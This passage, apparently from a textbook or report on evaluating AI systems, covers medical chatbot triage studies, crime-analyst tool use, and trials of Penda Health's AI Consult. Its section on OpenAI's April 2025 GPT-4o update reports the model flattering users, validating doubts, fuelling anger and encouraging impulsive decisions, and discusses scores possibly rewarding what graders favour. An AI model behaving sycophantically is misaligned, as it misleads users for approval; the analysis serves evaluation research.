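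The most widely reported result was that the chatbot *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning that its advice was not urgent enough. Medical Economics (2026) began its headline with "ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies". The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of just four cases. These cases covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis and two other well-known emergencies, none of the chatbot's 128 responses was an under-triage. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

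The prompt also instructed the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency and not to ask questions. OpenAI objected that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that real users would probably fare no better because they leave symptoms out. Resolving the disagreement would require studying conversations between people and the chatbot.

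*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the same 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
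| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though many told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood-sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. The scoring treated these first replies as final decisions.

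This doesn't show that the advice was safe. The models produced a new answer for each format, so their recommendations may have changed along with the scoring. A doctor who reviewed a small sample considered most of the answers safe but often disagreed with the original study about how urgent the cases were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations where researchers have written the patient's replies in advance. This would allow follow-up questions from the model, but it wouldn't show whether a real patient could answer them.

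Written cases work very well for testing whether one detail changes the response. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone may be suicidal. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with descriptions of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The test exposed this fault without participants, and 1,298 volunteers with ordinary symptoms would probably never have triggered it.

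| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether changing a detail changes the answer | What patients would type and how they would use the answer |
| Simulated patients | Whether a chatbot fails over several turns | How often it would fail with people |
| People randomly assigned to a chatbot or their usual sources | Whether the chatbot improves decisions on the set tasks | Whether it helps people who are really ill |
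| Records of people who chose a chatbot | What they reported and planned to do | Whether the chatbot changed their plans |

### Watching crime analysts work

A study without a comparison group can show how people use a system, especially if researchers record behaviour as well as opinions. For *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. Their new AI tool ranks past crimes by the probability of a link to the one under investigation, and shows which features contributed to each score. The analysts used it on real cases in 16 sessions, most lasting between 75 minutes and two hours. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked on the screen, and the software recorded their clicks.

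In questionnaires, the analysts said the tool was easy to use but had mixed views on how useful it was. The eye-tracker showed that they looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the case in other databases. Far down the list, they kept checking the columns for location and offender behaviour after they had stopped looking at the overall probabilities, a pattern that a questionnaire would probably have missed.

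The analysts could also open a table of shared behaviours that didn't depend on the AI's predictions. They opened it at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the AI to support their usual methods, not to replace them. This fits most of the sessions, but one analyst opened the table four times in the first session and only once in each of the next two, for 19 seconds and 11 seconds. That analyst may have begun to trust the ranking, or may have been checking other databases, which the equipment didn't record.

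Click records need careful interpretation too. In one session, the table was open for a total of 129 minutes, longer than most whole sessions. The analyst can't have been reading it all that time, since the work also involved other screens.

One of the charts displayed incorrect data by mistake, and analysts pointed this out during the study. The researchers discarded the results for that chart, but the incident is good evidence that at least some of the analysts were examining the output critically. The researchers could have measured how many were doing so by planting a known error and counting who noticed it.

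The study doesn't report whether the analysts found the right links, or whether they would have found more or fewer without the tool. Although the analysts didn't know it, every list included at least one genuinely linked crime in the top 20, so the study couldn't show what they would do if the AI left out the crime they needed.

### Confidence and competence

People can also misjudge what they have learned from an AI system. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots. One gave ordinary, complete answers, one asked users to explain the material back, one presented counterarguments, and one guided users with hints. Participants used their chatbot to learn a concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding, and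 a researcher graded their written explanation.

On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Users of the chatbot that made them explain the material back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Ranking the two chatbots by perceived understanding would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

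The difference in confidence and scores is suggestive, but the score difference on this task could be due to chance. The evidence from the puzzle is stronger. Users of the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and those who received guided hints did clearly better. According to the logs, most people in the hints group never pressed the buttons for an extra hint or the full solution, so if the design helped them, it was probably through the conversation itself.

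All four groups used AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether students learn less with a chatbot than without one. It also can't isolate the effect of explaining or receiving hints, because the three special chatbots gave shorter answers than the ordinary one and offered summaries and quizzes, which may have affected the results.

### What set tasks leave out

Researchers choose tasks that fit into a session and have answers they can score. The doctors in Bean and colleagues' study kept only scenarios they could agree on, and those scenarios described common conditions. Patients with two illnesses at once, or a worry they find hard to put into words, may have different problems with a chatbot. The clinic could make its tasks more realistic by basing them on conversations from its own records, including ones that patients abandoned.

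Being watched may have made participants more careful, as it can in usability tests. The crime analysts worked with their chins on a rest, in front of an eye-tracker and two researchers. The students shared their screens on a video call. A comparison group doesn't fully solve this problem, because being watched may change how people use AI more than it changes how they use a familiar website.

Short studies can't show how habits develop. The analyst who almost stopped opening the table might have gone back to it in the fourth session or never opened it again. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test months later, with some lists where the AI had missed the link.

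Even large trials are too small to reliably detect rare harms. By the formula for discovering usability problems, a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations had about a 16% chance of appearing in Bean and colleagues' 1,800 chatbot conversations. Showing that a chatbot causes such harm is even harder, because some people in the control group will also come to harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one to two dangerous decisions per 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group.

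## When the methods disagree and how to combine them

Every method misses some harms, so evaluators often use several. They then have to decide what to do when the results conflict. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT did well in tests but some staff who tried it had doubts.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested the model's behaviour. The company then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, who seemed to like it. The metrics in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns.

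OpenAI's staff also tried the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers giving their own opinions, not users being interviewed. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

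The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints and usage data to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

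OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy before its release. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a warning that the model flatters people is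 much more useful than a warning that it feels off.

The rollback did not solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, partly to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

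### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and block a release over the model's behaviour even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

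There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores from an offline evaluation of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many sycophantic replies remained.

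OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the evaluations scored replies similarly, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what the scoring method rewards. Having people rate a sample of conversations would help check this.

OpenAI has also published more about smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of test conversations, including one for emotional reliance, to evaluate an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after the update went live. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* did the same for a later update and included the company's first dedicated evaluations for users under 18.

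Outsiders will find it harder to check whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight. The best evidence would be a release that OpenAI held back on testers' advice despite good A/B results, but a company has little reason to publicise a problem that never reached its customers. Unwanted personality changes have continued to reach users. In November 2025, for example, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar.

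### How much should a tester's doubt count?

OpenAI had two favourable results and one vague objection, but counting results for and against is a poor way to weigh them. For each result, evaluators should ask how likely it would be if the model were sycophantic and how likely if it were sound. *Bayes' rule* combines these two likelihoods with the evaluators' initial suspicion:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | N) × P(N)]

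S means that the version is sycophantic, N means that it is not, and E is the evidence. P(S) is the probability we assign to S before seeing the evidence, and P(S | E) is the probability we assign to it afterwards.

Suppose 20% of candidate versions are sycophantic and the rest are sound, and users approve of 90% of each kind. Suppose also that a tester has doubts about 60% of the sycophantic versions and 15% of the sound ones, whether or not users approve. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 candidates.

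| Versions | Sycophantic | Sound | Share sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Users approve | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Users approve, tester has doubts | 108 | 108 | 50% |
| Users approve, tester has no doubts | 72 | 612 | 11% |

Approval is equally common for sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, so it leaves the suspicion at 20%. Testing a million users instead of a thousand would measure approval more precisely but would reveal no more about sycophancy. The tester's doubt is four times as likely for a sycophantic version, so it raises the suspicion to 50%. In these terms, OpenAI was wrong to treat the approval as cancelling out the doubt.

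User approval might even be weak evidence of sycophancy. If users approved of 95% of sycophantic versions and 80% of sound ones, their approval of a version would raise the probability that it is sycophantic from 20% to 23%. Higher approval for sycophantic versions is plausible, given that users of Claude rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

The A/B test correctly showed which version users preferred. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to four employees, users were also more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. But OpenAI also needed to know whether the model was telling people what they wanted to hear.

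### The case against acting on every doubt

In the invented example, half of the versions that worried the tester were sound. A company that blocked them all would lose 108 good releases, or 15% of the sound versions that users liked. If five testers each independently doubted 15% of sound versions, 56% of sound versions would draw an objection from at least one tester. Some of those versions might fix dangerous medical advice or make fewer factual errors, so delaying them could also do harm.

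A vague doubt may also be weaker evidence than in the example. Because testers get used to the old model, any change of tone can feel wrong at first. If they doubted 40% of sound versions rather than 15%, a doubt would raise the probability of a problem only from 20% to 27%.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer to the truth. The April warning became famous because it was right, while warnings about updates that turned out well rarely get published. OpenAI could estimate how reliable its testers' doubts are by recording them before every release and later checking which ones were right. It would need many releases and would also have to investigate the versions that nobody had doubted.

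The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a sycophantic version would do three times as much harm as delaying a sound one, the company should delay any version it thinks is more than 25% likely to be sycophantic. It would release a version at 20% and delay one at 50%.

A third option, usually available, is to find out what the tester noticed and test for it. If a tester says "it agrees with everything", evaluators can give the model bad business plans, or ask it the same question on behalf of people with opposite opinions, and count how often it takes the user's side. Suppose such a test catches 90% of sycophantic versions and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Of the 216 versions in the table that users liked and the tester doubted, it would stop 97 sycophantic ones and 11 sound ones.

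If the test were run only on versions the tester doubted, it would miss the 72 sycophantic versions that the tester had not doubted, so it is worth running on every candidate if it is cheap. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### When agreement proves little

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the clinic thinks its chatbot has a 50% chance of being safe, and that a survey would be favourable for 90% of safe chatbots and 30% of unsafe ones. A favourable survey raises the chance that the chatbot is safe to 75%. If interviews are equally reliable and their errors are independent of the survey's, favourable interviews raise it further, to 90%. But if the interviewer talks to the same satisfied patients and they always repeat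 their survey answers, the chance stays at 75%.

The clinic could easily make this mistake. Patients who abandon the chatbot don't see the survey on its last screen, don't give a star rating and don't volunteer for an interview. Three favourable results would then describe only the patients who stayed. Using different methods doesn't help unless at least one reaches the patients who left, for example through the clinic's list of registered patients.

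OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness because the company trained the April update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating as one of its A/B test metrics. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, which then improves its ratings in the test.

Combining methods works better when they fail for different reasons. A patient can be wrong about whether a medical chatbot's advice was safe, and a doctor reading the conversation can miss a symptom the patient never typed. Hospital records omit people who became ill and stayed at home. If all three sources suggest the advice was safe, a single mistake is unlikely to explain their agreement.

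If the methods covered the same people, period and question but their results still conflict, evaluators can look for a fact that would differ depending on which explanation is right. In the Anthropic cases, one such fact is whether complaints came mostly from one group of servers.

### Three ways to combine interviews and metrics

*Mixed methods* studies combine numbers with interviews or observation. *Triangulation* means comparing several kinds of evidence about the same question. The order in which evaluators use the methods affects what they can learn.

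| Design | At the clinic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run both in parallel, then compare | One team interviews nurses while another reviews escalation rates | The teams study different people or questions |
| Interviews first, then metrics | A nurse mentions phoning patients back, so the clinic starts counting those calls | Nobody counts a harm that no interviewee mentioned |
| Metrics first, then interviews | Escalations drop among older patients, so the clinic interviews some of them | Nobody asks about a harm that left the metrics unchanged |

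In a parallel study, each team should write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. Otherwise, an interviewer who knows that escalations have fallen may interpret every complaint as an explanation for the drop.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) combined logs, surveys and 20 interviews in one evaluation and used the interviews to explain patterns in the logs and surveys. AVA is an AI research assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports and declines to answer when it can't find enough evidence. In a survey, 89% of 118 users said they would recommend it, but the logs showed that 73.4% of all users had used it in only one session.

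The interviews suggest some reasons. People used AVA for facts with sources and turned to tools such as ChatGPT for other work, so they may not have needed it often. Most interviewees liked that AVA declined questions it couldn't answer, but one said that repeated refusals would send them to Google. AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions in the early weeks, when it had only about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew in July 2025. The team could test whether refusals discouraged return visits by checking whether people who joined after the expansion came back more often.

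But the interviewees came from survey respondents who had agreed to a follow-up, so the interviews and the survey could easily share a bias towards enthusiasts. One interviewee said that AVA took minutes to find what had sometimes taken four days. The study also offered AVA to a random 80% of registrants, and Karnatak and colleagues found no significant difference between those offered access and the rest in how much time people said AI saved them. Only 364 of 2,764 registrants completed the final survey. The question about time saved covered all AI tools, and most people still waiting for AVA used others, so AVA may have saved time without saving more than the other tools did.

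Starting with interviews or complaints is useful when nobody yet knows what to count. In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. That October, OpenAI published estimates of how common these signs were. The emails could not have provided these estimates, but without the emails and similar reports, the company might have taken even longer to start counting.

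Starting with metrics helps evaluators choose whom to interview. Researchers did this with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors but see patients on their own. In the first version of AI Consult, from 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get advice from one of OpenAI's models.

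Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, first examined the logs of 258,106 visits. Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. But the ratings came only from visits in which clinicians chose to ask the tool for advice. They did so in only 21.7% of visits overall, though this rose from 4% to 47% over eight months.

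The researchers then picked eight of the 16 clinics, including both high-use and low-use ones, and interviewed staff there. Some clinicians consulted the tool only when a case seemed complex. Others complained of slow internet, or of advice to use medicines unavailable in Kenya. A few had seen it misidentify a medicine, for example by classifying a cough syrup as an antibiotic.

These answers revealed a weakness in the design. Clinicians who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis have no reason to press the button, so the tool could not correct some of the mistakes where it would have helped most. Obong'o and colleagues recommend finding alternatives to waiting for clinicians to ask, and Penda's next version ran automatically.

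One clinician also said that patients had become noticeably more satisfied since the tool arrived. Penda's satisfaction score had risen from about 74 to 77, but there was no comparison group. A later randomised trial of the new version found no difference in satisfaction between patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and those whose clinicians didn't. The earlier rise may therefore have had another cause.

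### AI Consult in 39,849 visits

The new version of AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means it has found no problem, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated the decision support tool in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could compare both groups on the same metric.

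That metric was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last check in at least one area still found a serious problem. During the first month, it was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were good, so clinicians were either missing or ignoring them.

The metric could not distinguish these explanations, so staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic. They found that the tool had become so slow that its advice often arrived too late. Testing before release had not revealed this because the delay grew as more clinicians used the tool at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, and coached them to write during the visit.

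From March 2025, Penda encouraged clinicians to use the advice, in what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Clinicians who used the tool effectively coached others, and each clinician saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

To judge the quality of care, 108 doctors used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, after active deployment began, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors were 13% less common. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it.

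Active deployment probably contributed to this. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which chance could explain, and 13% afterwards. But Penda introduced the coaching for the whole group after making the tool faster and improving its prompts, so the study can't separate these effects. The main result is therefore the combined effect of the tool, coaching and comparison with peers. A clinic that only installed the software might see less improvement.

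A survey of clinicians was even more favourable. All 36 respondents who had AI Consult said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But another 21 clinicians with the tool didn't respond. Clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved for a while and then slipped back, and they may also have been less inclined to answer a survey. Some respondents mentioned problems, including one who wrote that the tool "can mislead".

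Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no outcome recorded. The reports also reflected factors other than health. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicines (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

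### Did care improve, or only the notes?

The doctors who rated the visits judged diagnosis and treatment from notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes. By the end, the typical note had 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Suppose two clinicians ask about chest pain, but only the one with AI Consult writes down the answer. A doctor reading the notes could conclude that the other clinician forgot to ask.

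The raters' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is less of a concern than the possibility that all the raters preferred fuller notes, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, while a shared preference could create one.

Korom and colleagues also had two AI models rate the visits. Both models' ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the doctors' ratings did (13%). The models' ratings add little independent support because AI Consult, like the rating models, ran on a model from OpenAI, and clinicians with the tool had been revising their notes until a similar model stopped flagging problems. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible reason for the larger effect.

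There is better evidence that the alerts identified real problems. Doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The choice of tests showed no such pattern, so the left-in-red rate was a better guide to the quality of diagnosis than to the quality of test choices.

Staff filed 12 reports of safety problems, which provided information that the averages could not. Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report concerned a baby with low oxygen who died early in the rollout. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, advice that would have passed a test of the model alone. But alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

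### The trial that followed patients

The next study, a randomised trial, recorded outcomes for a larger share of patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers telephoned patients after three and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided, without knowing which group a patient was in, whether treatment had failed. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

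| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of care, as graded by doctors | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients' outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Median time with the clinician | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

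The failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. This may be an example of Simpson's paradox, because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without and 1,088 with it.

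The adjusted result is also uncertain, with a range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports it as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not statistically significant. More patients had treatment failures in the AI group than in the other group (102 compared with 94), but readers could easily take NPR's wording to mean that fewer did.

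The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult improved patients' outcomes, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better-graded care. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. If the tool prevented 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, as in the rollout study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Detecting this would take about 38,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

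Clinicians also had less encouragement to follow the advice than in the rollout study, because the trial added no incentives. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel rated 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and judged 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Some of the control group had probably used AI Consult during the rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

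Another possibility is that the tool improved notes more than care. The panel again graded quality from written records. The researchers found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as whether children and adults with fever received the right antibiotics, though these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, so the tool may have changed some prescriptions.

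Penda could distinguish better care from better notes by sending actors to the clinics with the same rehearsed symptoms. The actors would record what each clinician asked, examined and prescribed, regardless of what the clinician wrote down. This would measure the quality of care directly and need far fewer visits than a trial that measures treatment failure, but it would cover only conditions that an actor can imitate.

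Interviews can also reveal benefits that the trial's measure might miss. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until AI Consult advised her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said that without the alert, he would have gone home. If he had then recovered from his cold within 14 days, a telephone survey would have recorded that his treatment had worked.
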